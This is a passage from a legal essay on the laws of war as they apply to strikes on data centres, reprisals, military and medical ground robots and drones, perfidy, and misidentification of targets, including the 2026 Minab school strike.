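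The ICRC's commentary takes the opposite view, stating in a passage that Gaudreau quotes that there can be "no question of creating conditions conducive to surrender" through attacks that incidentally harm civilians. *Critiquing the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's Interpretation of the Rules* (Andemariam, Tesfalidet and Affa, 2025) challenges the award at length. The award was the only one of the commission's fifteen to contain a non-unanimous decision. The majority could already rely on the naval base, so its remark about pressure is weak authority for bombing anything without a military role.

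Ukraine's long-range strikes have raised the issue again. Euromaidan Press' *Russia and Ukraine justify their strikes the same way* describes attacks on Russia's power grid, ports, shipping and warehouses, part of a campaign that President Zelensky presented in June 2026 as a way to press for an end to the war. That aim does not make the strikes unlawful. Ukraine may destroy a depot that fuels Russian tanks even if it mainly hopes that Moscow will negotiate, but that hope does not justify destroying a depot that fuels only buses.

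### Damage to an economy or an AI industry

RUSI suggests that Iran had several reasons for attacking the Amazon sites. The strikes could frighten investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, whose shares matter to the US stock market. The strikes could also disrupt military systems or reveal something about them, and they could make ordinary people feel the war by stopping their payments and apps. Only harm to military systems could satisfy Article 52, and Iran would have had little confidence of causing it.

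An attacker may welcome economic damage from a strike that also offers a separate and sufficient military advantage. The strike becomes legally problematic when economic damage is the only advantage it offers. In his Lieber Institute analysis of the Wildberries campaign, Khachatryan notes that Ukraine announced an operation against the company's payment systems and contact centres as part of it. These are unrelated to drone components, and he takes their inclusion as evidence that Ukraine was targeting the business as a whole.

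A strike on an AI company may bring a military advantage, even if the advantage comes later. Suppose a company's cluster is training a model to find artillery in satellite images, and the army is due to receive the model in two months. Destroying the cluster could keep the model from the army for much of the year, unless the company had a recent copy of the half-trained model and other chips to finish training it. An attacker with good evidence of the planned delivery, and of how hard the chips would be to replace, could reasonably call that advantage definite.

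General damage to a country's AI industry does not satisfy Article 52 if the military benefit is speculative. On the public evidence, that was true of the damage to Yandex. Some of the computing power it lost might one day have gone into models that helped the Russian army, but nobody has identified a model that the army was waiting for.

### Retaliation and reprisals

Zelensky explained the first Yandex strike with the words "We hit back". President Putin had similarly defended Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power system in 2022 by asking "But who started it?" Such statements are about the enemy's behaviour, and even if true, they don't show what a target was being used for. Russia's claim that Ukrainian data centres process intelligence data, however, is about the targets. If it were true of a particular building, it would help to show that the building was a military objective.

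A wish to retaliate does not make an attack unlawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), Schmitt explains that a strike on a valid military objective needs no special excuse if it complies with the other rules. So Zelensky's words do not prove that the Yandex strikes were illegal. Ukraine would still need a military reason for striking each site, and he did not give one in his answer.

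Governments sometimes give both military and non-military reasons for a strike. Meduza cites a Financial Times reporter who was told by a senior Ukrainian official that the Wildberries strikes were retaliation for Russian attacks on Nova Poshta. That account and Zelensky's claim about drone parts could both be true, but only Zelensky's claim is relevant to whether the warehouses were military objectives.

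If the target is civilian, an attacker that relies on the enemy's conduct has to invoke the law of reprisals. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act done to make an enemy stop its own violations of the laws of war. States developed the practice because they had no dependable way to enforce those laws, and they attached strict conditions to it:

- The purpose must be to make the enemy comply. Revenge and punishment do not qualify, and the reprisal must end once the enemy complies.
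- Other means must have failed, and the enemy should normally have had a warning.
- The harm must not be excessive compared with the enemy's violation, though it may be of a different kind.
- The decision must come from the highest level of government.

The enemy must also have broken the laws of war first. Russia launched large-scale strikes on Ukrainian cities after an explosion damaged the Kerch bridge to Crimea in October 2022. Milanovic and Schmitt concluded in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* that the attack on the bridge did not violate international law. If they were right, the attack did not meet this condition.

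For Russia and Ukraine, meeting these conditions would not be enough when the target is civilian. Article 52(1) of Additional Protocol I, which binds both states, provides that civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals". According to an ICRC statement in 1News' *What international law says about Russia striking Ukraine's energy grid* (2026), this protection in principle covers the parts of power systems that provide essential services to civilians.

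According to Gaudreau, five states had made declarations by 2003 about their right to respond to violations: Egypt, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. Egypt, Germany and Italy keep the right to react with all means "admissible under international law", which is puzzling because the treaty leaves almost no reprisals admissible. France's declaration is also ambiguous. The British declaration is a clear reservation. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects, the United Kingdom claims a right to take measures that the treaty otherwise forbids, after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level.

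Lindsay Moir, a British professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Reprisals Against Enemy Civilians, the Object and Purpose of Additional Protocol I* (2024) that the United Kingdom's reservation is invalid as far as it allows attacks on civilians. He reasons that each reprisal tends to provoke another, which leaves civilians on both sides less safe and defeats the purpose of the treaty. This is his answer to a defence the United Kingdom could raise, that the threat of reprisals protects its own population. No state has objected to the reservation, but he does not take this as approval. Because his argument concerns harm to people, it is less decisive for an attack on an empty building.

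Neither Russia nor Ukraine is among the five. A state can make a reservation only when it signs or joins a treaty, so neither can add one now. Russia's earlier strikes on Ukrainian data centres did not give Ukraine a right to attack the Yandex sites if those sites were civilian.

The position is less clear for Iran, Israel and the United States, which are not parties to the treaty. *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, Moir's longer study of the customary rules, finds it more likely than not that customary law forbids reprisals against enemy civilians. The evidence for a customary ban on reprisals against civilian objects is thinner. The ICRC's study of customary law claims a ban only for objects protected by the Geneva Conventions or the 1954 convention on cultural property, and the United States disputes a general ban. Schmitt thinks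 the human rights arguments against reprisals are much weaker for objects than for people.

Customary law may therefore permit some reprisals against civilian data centres, but it would not cover Iran's strikes on Amazon. Schmitt writes in his primer that a state may take reprisals only against the state responsible for the violation, so Iran could not answer American violations by attacking Kuwait. He was less categorical in 2023, when he thought the legal case against reprisals on an offender's allies was "somewhat weak", though likely to prevail. But he reported universal agreement that neutral states may not be targets of reprisals. He and Klonowska write that the UAE and Bahrain became parties to a conflict with Iran only when Iran bombarded them.

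The same limits apply to the United States. In July 2026 President Trump threatened to destroy one Iranian bridge or power plant each time Iran fired at a ship in the Strait of Hormuz. Writing in Just Security, Schmitt interprets this as a threat of reprisal and says the United States could not justify such strikes as reprisals, partly because it was not the victim of the attacks on shipping. Each bridge or power plant would have to qualify as a military objective in its own right.

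## Robots, drones and vehicles

Article 52 applies to drones and ground robots just as it does to buildings, but their status can change with each new load or owner. A wedding photographer's quadcopter may belong to a reconnaissance platoon two months later, and a ground robot that takes ammunition to the front in the morning may bring back a wounded soldier in the afternoon.

Military robots and drones are now common. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026.

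### What makes each machine a target

The table gives the usual answer for eight kinds of machine, assuming that destroying the machine would also bring a definite military advantage.

| Machine | What makes it a military objective | When that ends | What the operator's status adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone or combat robot | Its nature | When it is no longer a weapon | Nothing; it is a target even with no operator |
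| Commercial drone flown by soldiers | Scouting or attacking, or standing ready to | The unit gives it up for good | The enemy may attack the soldiers separately |
| Supply robot | Carrying ammunition, fuel or food to troops | The army gives it other work for good | A civilian who steers ammunition to a firing position probably loses protection while doing so |
| Mine-clearing robot | Opening a route for troops | The military task is over and no other is planned | Army engineers are lawful targets; civilian deminers are not |
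| Police drone | Finding enemy forces for the army | It returns to police work | Police are civilians unless the state has made them part of its armed forces |
| Farm or delivery drone | Military use, or a firm plan for it | The use or plan ends | A farmer loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Journalist's drone | Supplying pictures that the army uses in operations | The supply ends | Journalists are civilians |
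| Aid agency's drone | Military use by anyone | The use ends | Relief workers have additional protection of their own |

The same model can appear in several rows. THeMIS, a tracked robot about two metres long from the Estonian company Milrem Robotics, can carry anti-tank missiles, launch drones, fight fires or evacuate casualties. It is military by nature when fitted with missiles, but a civilian object when a city fire brigade fits it with a hose. Similarly, a mine-clearing robot contributes to military action if it clears a road for an armoured column, but not if it clears a wheat field for a charity.

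Capability is a poor test, as farm and delivery drones show. Almost any drone that can lift a tank of pesticide can also lift a mortar bomb, so Alcala and Nasu's broad reading of purpose could expose a whole region's farm equipment to attack, while Schmitt's stricter reading would not.

A journalist's drone is harder to classify if it broadcasts live. If the pilot sends the pictures to an artillery battery, the drone is helping the battery to aim. But if an artillery officer just happens to see them on television, calling the drone a military objective would require a very broad reading of the word "use", although the journalist would be wise to delay the broadcast.

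Whether an operator may be attacked must be judged separately from whether the machine may be attacked. The ICRC says in its answers on drones that operators have the same legal status as the pilots of crewed aircraft, however far they are from the fighting. An enemy may therefore attack a military drone pilot in a barracks hundreds of kilometres from any drone. A civilian volunteer might fly his own quadcopter to direct artillery, then go home and put it on a shelf. If he does this only once, he regains his protection from attack when he stops. If he has agreed to fly again tomorrow, the drone on the shelf may still be a military objective because of its intended future use, but the attacker would have to take into account the expected harm to everyone in the house.

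### Disabled and captured machines

Article 41 does not protect a disabled robot as it does a wounded soldier, because a robot has no life to spare. A robot that has lost a track may also be repaired overnight and return to action. An attacker may keep firing at a disabled robot as long as destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, for example by preventing its recovery, but that advantage no longer exists once the robot is burnt out.

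A white flag on a robot does not change the robot's own status, but it could matter as a message if the soldiers who sent the robot are offering to surrender.

Article 52 mentions capture alongside destruction, but taking a machine without violence is not an attack and falls under different rules. Christopher Malis and Hitoshi Nasu explain these rules in *The THeMIS Bounty Part I* (Articles of War, 2022), written after a Russian research centre offered a cash reward for a captured THeMIS robot. The laws of war forbid putting a price on a person's head, but no equivalent rule exists for property. Seizing enemy property is lawful if the necessities of war imperatively demand it. Malis and Nasu think Russia could meet this standard if it wanted the robot for reconnaissance, but they doubt copying its technology would be enough.

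Capturing a machine changes who may attack it. If Russian troops repair a captured Ukrainian robot and send it back to the front, it becomes a military objective for Ukraine. Under Article 39 of Additional Protocol I, the Russian troops would have to remove any Ukrainian military insignia before using the robot in an attack.

### People who surrender to a machine

Soldiers now surrender to drones and robots, but there is disagreement about when their surrender takes effect. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme, begun in 2022, gives Russian soldiers surrender instructions through a hotline. The soldier goes to an agreed place, waits for a quadcopter and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian troops.

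Some lawyers hold that nobody can surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take prisoners. After receiving legal advice to this effect, American Apache pilots in Iraq killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte reject such a strict rule in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They compare the drone to a lone infantryman who meets a group of Russians and leads them back to his unit. The drone does not need to be armed either, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic.

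Their comparison works for a quadcopter that can hover, signal and guide a surrendering soldier, but less well for an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left and no way to answer. Even then, the wording of Article 41 favours the soldier. It protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and does not mention custody, according to the treaty extract published by DCAF, a Geneva centre for security sector governance. The requirement that the enemy be able to accept the surrender comes mainly from military and expert manuals.

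The timing also determines when the captor's other duties begin. If a soldier is in Ukraine's power as soon as he follows the drone, he is already a prisoner of war, and Ukraine owes him food, medical care and protection during the walk. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte admit that a drone operator may find these duties difficult to meet, for instance if the prisoner is injured or other Ukrainian units do not know he has surrendered.

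The practice has since spread to ground robots. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to one near Lyman in January 2026, probably the first such case on record, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that more than 100 soldiers surrendered that winter with the help of Ukrainian robots and drones. President Zelensky later said that uncrewed systems had taken a Russian position without infantry and that the soldiers there had surrendered. He did not name the operation, but 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it was one by the Khartiya brigade north of Kharkiv in December 2025.

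A machine that accepts a surrender is not protected from attack. Russian forces may lawfully shoot down a Ukrainian drone that is leading prisoners away, because it is still doing military work. The Ukrainian operator must not harm the prisoners while they comply. The ICRC warns that an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, may fail to recognise a surrender. In that case, legal responsibility lies with the people who sent it to a place where soldiers were likely to surrender.

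Geneva Call's *Guidelines & Key Issues* (2026), a booklet written for Ukraine's forces by an organisation that promotes the laws of war, recommends using uncrewed systems, where feasible, to pass on instructions for surrendering safely. It does not settle when a surrendering soldier becomes a prisoner.

### Medical robots

Medical transports have special protection beyond that of ordinary civilian objects. Additional Protocol I defines a medical transport as any military or civilian vehicle, vessel or aircraft that is "assigned exclusively to medical transportation", even if only for a time, and is under the control of a competent authority of one of the warring parties. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard explains these conditions for land vehicles in Chatham House's *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict* (2026). During the assignment, the vehicle may carry only the wounded and sick,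 medical staff, and medical equipment or supplies.

The definition does not require a driver, so an uncrewed vehicle can qualify. Malis and Nasu apply Article 35 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects transports of wounded soldiers, to THeMIS without difficulty. The enemy must "respect and protect" such a vehicle, which means not attacking it or arbitrarily obstructing it.

Ukraine has robots designed to evacuate casualties. The Maul Evac, which the country's First Separate Medical Battalion conceived with the manufacturer DevDroid, carries one casualty in a closed compartment. *Robot rescue*, an article in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, describes a six-hour mission to fetch a Ukrainian soldier with a shattered foot who had spent a month about 30 kilometres behind Russian lines. The robot lost a wheel to a mine on the way but remained controllable. If the medical battalion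 uses such a robot only to evacuate casualties, the robot has a strong claim to special protection, even when it is travelling empty to a casualty.

The protection has not kept these vehicles safe. In Euromaidan Press' *Four ground robots for one evacuation*, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a company in the same battalion, says about 15 Russian drones, as well as artillery, attacked one robot. He says Russian forces are not systematically hunting robots but try to hit anything that moves. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, Russian forces are failing to distinguish medical vehicles from other targets.

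A Russian drone pilot may have some reason to suspect that a Ukrainian ground robot is carrying explosives. In January 2026 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade released footage of one carrying 12 anti-tank mines into a building where Russian troops were sheltering. A closed compartment makes it harder to tell from the air whether a robot holds a casualty or explosives, but it can also protect the casualty. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone rescue mission hit mid-operation* reports that armour saved a wounded man from further injury when a drone struck his robot during a 58-kilometre evacuation.

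A medical vehicle loses its special protection if its operators use it, outside its humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy, such as carrying ammunition or sending pictures of enemy trenches to an artillery unit. A camera used for steering does not remove protection, because the robot needs it to reach the patient. Protection normally ends only after the operators fail to heed a warning that sets, where appropriate, a reasonable time limit. A robot that was never a medical transport does not have this protection, so an attacker need not give a warning before destroying one that carries ammunition.

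Article 35 allows the captor of a medical vehicle to keep it, provided the captor cares for the wounded aboard. The American and Norwegian manuals permit such seizures in fairly general terms. Malis and Nasu would allow only incidental capture, for example when the front line moves past a garage. On their reading, Russian soldiers who went looking for an evacuation robot to collect the reward would violate the law by deliberately interfering with medical work. This interpretation fits the purpose of the protection better, though the manuals show that not all states accept it.

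### Ammunition out, wounded back

Most of Ukraine's robots are not purpose-built ambulances. A soldier of the Third Assault Brigade quoted in Small Wars Journal (2025) lists their main roles as logistics and evacuation, followed by engineering and then attacks. Kohanets reports in *Ukraine Third Army Corps Deploys Ground Robots to Evacuate 600 Wounded Soldiers* that the corps completed more than 18,000 robot missions in its first year, moving 4,500 tons of cargo and evacuating more than 600 wounded soldiers, or roughly one for every 30 missions.

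A robot's work can change quickly. Near Kupiansk, drones attacked a pickup truck carrying Ukrainian paratroopers and severely wounded one of them. The soldiers redirected a nearby supply robot that had just finished a delivery, loaded the wounded man onto it and sent him to medics. The Ukrainian military's account, *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025), says a delay of 10 to 15 minutes might have killed him.

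Malis and Nasu would probably deny special protection to a robot that alternates between medical and other work. They argue that a THeMIS that split its time between evacuation and clearing routes would not be "exclusively" assigned to medical work. Gillard's account is more favourable to the robot, because it allows the assignment to be temporary as long as it is exclusive while it lasts. Article 8 of Additional Protocol I supports her by defining temporary medical transports as those devoted exclusively to medical purposes "for limited periods", and it sets no minimum length for those periods.

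On this reading, which is the better one, the Kupiansk robot's status changed during a single trip. It was a military objective while it carried supplies to the troops, and remained one when empty because the army was presumably going to load it again. It could become a medical transport when the brigade assigned it to carry the casualty, and would stay one until he reached the medics. It would not have qualified with a crate of ammunition still aboard.

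The control requirement may be the weak point. Gillard says the competent authority for military vehicles is the relevant branch of the armed forces, but she found no examples of how authorities had exercised this control in wartime. A recorded order from the brigade would be much better evidence of a medical assignment than a pilot's private decision to turn the robot round.

If an army laid a casualty on every returning robot to shield its supply fleet, the robots would be protected only on the return journey. The enemy could still attack them on their next trip to the front, and will often lose little by waiting an hour or two.

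Whatever the robot's status, a wounded soldier it carries is protected as a person if he has stopped fighting, so a drone pilot may not attack the robot in order to kill him. The law is less clear when the robot is a military objective and an attack aimed at it would also kill him. Lawyers disagree over whether wounded soldiers count under the proportionality rule, whose text mentions only civilians. Wounded civilians plainly count. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* that Ukraine's K-2 brigade used a robot that usually hauls ammunition to evacuate people from a house hit by a Russian drone. An attacker would have had to consider those people's lives on any view of the rule.

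Robots may also change what armies owe the enemy's wounded. The First Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded, but a commander can often object that sending stretcher-bearers would be too dangerous. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* points out that this objection is weaker when only a machine is at risk. The argument is persuasive, although robots are limited in number and losing one may mean the next casualty has to wait.

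### Medical drones

In October 2026 Ukraine released footage of a six-rotor drone lifting a wounded soldier out of an area under constant drone attack. Newdick (2026), in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield*, says this would be a world first. A drone that evacuates the wounded or delivers only blood could be a medical aircraft. A drone that takes bandages and food to healthy soldiers is also doing military supply work.

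Medical aircraft have less secure protection than medical vehicles on land, because an enemy has little time to identify them. Under Additional Protocol I, it depends on where they fly:

- **Over areas that their own side controls,** the enemy must respect them without any prior agreement.
- **Over the zone where opposing ground forces are in contact,** they are fully protected only if the two sides have agreed on the flight. Without an agreement they fly at their own risk, but the enemy must respect them once it recognises them as medical.
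- **Over areas that the enemy controls,** they need the enemy's prior agreement.

The drone therefore flew at its own risk unless Moscow and Kyiv had agreed on the October flight. The lack of an agreement would not by itself make it lawful for a Russian pilot who recognised the casualty beneath the drone to shoot it down.

Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* lists several articles on medical aircraft. One of them, Article 28, bars these aircraft from collecting or transmitting intelligence, though they may carry equipment used solely for navigation, communication or identification. They also may not search for wounded people in the contact zone or over enemy territory without prior agreement. A drone that flies straight to a known casualty complies with this rule more easily than one that circles the battlefield with a thermal camera.

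The enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection. States wrote this rule for aircraft with a pilot who could hear a radio call or see a signal. A medical drone's operator may be many kilometres away on an encrypted link, so the two sides would need to agree on a way to send the operator the order.

### Marking and the digital emblem

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal show an enemy that a person, building or vehicle has special protection. They do not create that protection, so an attacker who knows that an unmarked robot is evacuating casualties must still respect it. But without the marking, the attacker may have no way to know that the robot is protected. The Geneva Call booklet says that drones and robots on humanitarian missions must be clearly identifiable, with transponders or signal lights where possible, and that nobody may use them for military purposes.

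On the Ukrainian front, a painted red cross may not show up on the low-resolution cameras of cheap attack drones, and some medics think it makes them a target. "The Russians are actively destroying the red cross," a Ukrainian paramedic told RFE/RL. If he is right, making the cross easier to see will not by itself protect his crews. RFE/RL also cited a Health Ministry count of at least 443 emergency vehicles damaged or destroyed since 2022, but the count does not show how many were marked or deliberately attacked.

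After the ICRC observed in the 1970s that a visual sign alone could no longer provide effective protection, states supplemented the emblem with light and radio signals for medical units and transports in Additional Protocol I. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues argue in *A next generation protective emblem* that the emblem's visibility has not kept pace with autonomous weapons, which may detect targets by infrared or radar. These sensors could pick up a beacon on an evacuation robot, but the beacon would also reveal the robot's position to an enemy that ignored the signal.

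The ICRC is developing a digital emblem because an intruder in a computer network cannot see the red cross on a hospital's roof. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, describe it as a simple marker that the whole world could recognise. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* says the organisation chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem after nearly four years of consultations.

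The emblem would rely on a cryptographic signature, a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. A military hacker's software would look for the signature on a server and verify it before doing any damage. The emblem would show a hacker who is willing to obey the law that the system belongs to, say, a hospital or a Red Cross society, but it would not block an intrusion.

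The emblem is still a prototype. The ICRC presented it in Geneva on 9 July 2026 and opened a second phase of work the same day. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that testing and refinement will take several years. Two international bodies have to agree on technical standards. States would also have to add the emblem to the treaties, either by amending the annex to Additional Protocol I that covers signals or by negotiating a new protocol, which would take longer. So far, states have only adopted a resolution at the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent that encourages the ICRC to continue its consultations.

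The digital emblem would benefit robots indirectly. It could mark the servers that a medical battalion uses to control its evacuation robots, and so discourage a cyber operation against those servers. A drone pilot looking at a robot from above would not see the emblem on screen.

An army could abuse the emblem by placing it on a server that runs targeting software. The signature makes it difficult for outsiders to forge the emblem, but it cannot stop a government authorised to issue emblems from giving one to its own military network. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that adding the emblem to the treaties would make states' existing duty to suppress misuse apply to it. States are least reliable in carrying out that duty when they are responsible for the misuse themselves. Gisel also argues that visibility protects. In 1864, he says, some might have feared that marking ambulances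 would attract more attacks, but the opposite happened. The Ukrainian paramedic's experience suggests that whether visibility protects depends on the enemy.

### Perfidy and disguise

Misusing the red cross is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt, but other kinds of deception are often lawful. Articles of War's *I Spy* (2025) notes that the Hague Regulations of 1907 expressly permit ruses of war. These include camouflage, decoys and false information, so an army may paint a robot to look like a bush.

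Perfidy, a narrower idea, means leading an enemy to believe that the laws of war protect someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by this means. Soldiers would clearly break this rule if they sent explosives into a trench on a robot made to look as if it was collecting the wounded, and the explosion killed people who had held their fire because of the disguise.

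Ukraine's Operation Spider Web is much harder to classify. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters at four Russian air bases from lorries parked nearby, at places such as fuel stations. Ukrainian agents had hidden the drones under the remote-controlled roofs of wooden cabins that looked like ordinary cargo. Russian drivers delivered the cabins, apparently without knowing what was inside. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while Yamada (2025), a Japanese air force officer, counts about 12 confirmed by images.

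The bombers were military by nature, so the targets were lawful. Articles of War's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025) then considers the lorries, and mainly argues that the law closely restricts the military exploitation of civilians but is much more permissive about objects. The American manual explicitly allows a party to use a civilian object for military purposes and thereby convert it into a military objective. Canada's manual treats civilian vehicles as military objectives if they contain military equipment. Russian forces could therefore have attacked the lorries if they had discovered the drones inside, but they would have had to weigh the likely deaths of the unwitting drivers, who were still civilians.

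On the known facts, the operation was probably a lawful ruse, although there is a reasonable argument that it was perfidious. The lorries looked civilian, Russian forces were obliged to spare civilian lorries, and Ukraine relied on this to get its drones close to the bases. But the treaty forbids perfidy only when it is the means of killing, injuring or capturing someone, and the targets were parked bombers. Even if the strikes killed someone at a base, anyone alleging a breach would have to show that the disguise caused the death. The drones flew the last part of the journey undisguised, and the guards were free to shoot at them. Deaths that followed more directly from the disguise could change the conclusion.

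The use of the drivers is a more serious concern. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I prohibits using the movements of civilians to shield or favour military operations. Ukraine could reply that it was hiding the drones, not counting on Russia to hold its fire to spare the drivers. That is an answer to the charge of using them as human shields in the usual sense, but it is less convincing against the wider ban on using civilian movements to favour military operations, since the drivers' ordinary journeys brought the drones to the bases.

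A later American case fits the ban on perfidy more closely because people died. According to Zagaris (2026), in *Did the U.S. Plane Resembling a Civilian Plane Used in Boat Strike*, the United States used a secret aircraft painted to look civilian in its first attack on a boat, on 2 September 2025, which killed 11 people. The American manual, as quoted by MyBaseGuide, includes "feigning civilian status and then attacking" among its examples of perfidy. Whether the ban applies depends on whether there was an armed conflict and whether the aircraft's appearance deceived the people on the boat, which is uncertain if they never saw it.

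Even lawful disguise can put civilians at greater risk. After Spider Web, a Russian guard has reason to worry about any lorry parked near an air base, though almost all of them carry ordinary goods. He may not lawfully treat every lorry as a military objective. Before attacking one, he needs evidence about that particular lorry, such as an opening roof or an intercepted signal. On its own territory, Russia can also stop and search lorries or keep them away from its bases, which is far safer for the drivers than shooting.

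The rules that require a defender to keep military objects away from civilians do little to prevent such disguises. They apply only as far as is feasible and only in areas that a party controls, and Ukraine did not control Russian roads. Delivery drones and farm robots could pose the same danger if armies began to hide weapons in them. An attack drone painted in a parcel company's colours might break no rule if it destroyed only an unstaffed radar, but soldiers who had seen it would be quicker to shoot at real delivery drones.

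## Misidentification and how sure an attacker must be

Misidentification means attacking an object in the mistaken belief that it is a military objective. An attacker who understands the rules on military objectives can still destroy a civilian building by getting the facts wrong. Enemy disguise causes some of these mistakes, but the best-documented cases have more ordinary causes, such as an outdated map.

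### How a civilian object comes to look military

In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The crew thought they were bombing the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which would have been a lawful target, but their map was out of date. China and Serbia rejected this explanation. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) cites the international lawyer Marko Milanovic, who accepts that the mistake was honest but doubts it was reasonable, because there were plenty of feasible ways to avoid it.

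Attackers can misidentify objects that look alike. Whoever shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014 may have mistaken it for a military transport plane, although Hathaway and Khan note that they could easily have found out it was not. Small drones of the same model are harder to tell apart and, unlike airliners, don't fly to a published timetable.

Nearby military activity can also make an ordinary object look threatening. In January 2020 Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing 176 people. It blamed human error and said the aircraft had turned towards a sensitive military base. Iran had struck American bases in Iraq with missiles the same day, which probably put its air defence crews on edge.

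With data centres, an attacker is more likely to err by assuming that a building serves an army because the company does, as in Tasnim's list of American technology sites. A site on such a list is a military objective only if the company does its work for the army in that region and in that building, and still does so on the day of the attack. Even if each condition is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

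The current use of a data centre is especially uncertain because workloads move between sites. A report that a targeting program runs at a certain site may be wrong within hours, while a map may take years to go out of date.

Image-recognition software can also misidentify objects. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German defence company and a research institute, describes a hypothetical submarine crew using software to examine a fishing boat through the periscope. The boat carries a harpoon, which makes the software more likely to classify it as military. A heat map shows the crew which part of the image influenced the software, so they can discount it. The example is a mock-up and does not show how common such errors are.

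### The primary school in Minab

The most closely examined case of 2026 is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks. The case is relevant to data centres because the mistake arose in target records, and an attacker would depend on similar records to judge a data centre.

At least one American missile hit the school during the morning session. The monitoring group Airwars puts the death toll at 157 to 168 and has identified 123 children among the dead, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

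The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes how, between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. The school had a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls in blue and pink, and anyone could see the change in unclassified satellite images. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from that listing without checking it against newer information.

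The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that at least one American analyst noticed the school and flagged the change in 2019, using a software tool not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected the entry.

Other safeguards had weakened too. The Pentagon keeps "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that updated them, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that updates stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old target intelligence.

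Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, because the United States has been slow to publish its own. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that in mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the investigators' report until after the midterm elections.

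Accounts also conflict about the role of software. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error. It described a target list the United States had compiled over decades, and human reviewers who would have looked over each target in the last day or two before an attack. In September, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon's investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts.

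Both accounts could be right. The wrong entry was in the database long before the war, and software may then have carried it into the strike plan faster than people could check it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify an intelligence failure it did not create. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. The first hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the second hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed at least 10. Her comparison suggests the underlying problem is older than the software.

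### How much of the harm comes from misidentification

No public study measures how often attackers misidentify data centres or drones. The best figures concern American air strikes on the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon for its records and obtained more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties. She published the results in The New York Times as *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan 2021).

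The Pentagon judged in its own assessments that misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases, but newspaper reporters who visited the sites of strikes found that it accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths, according to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders*.

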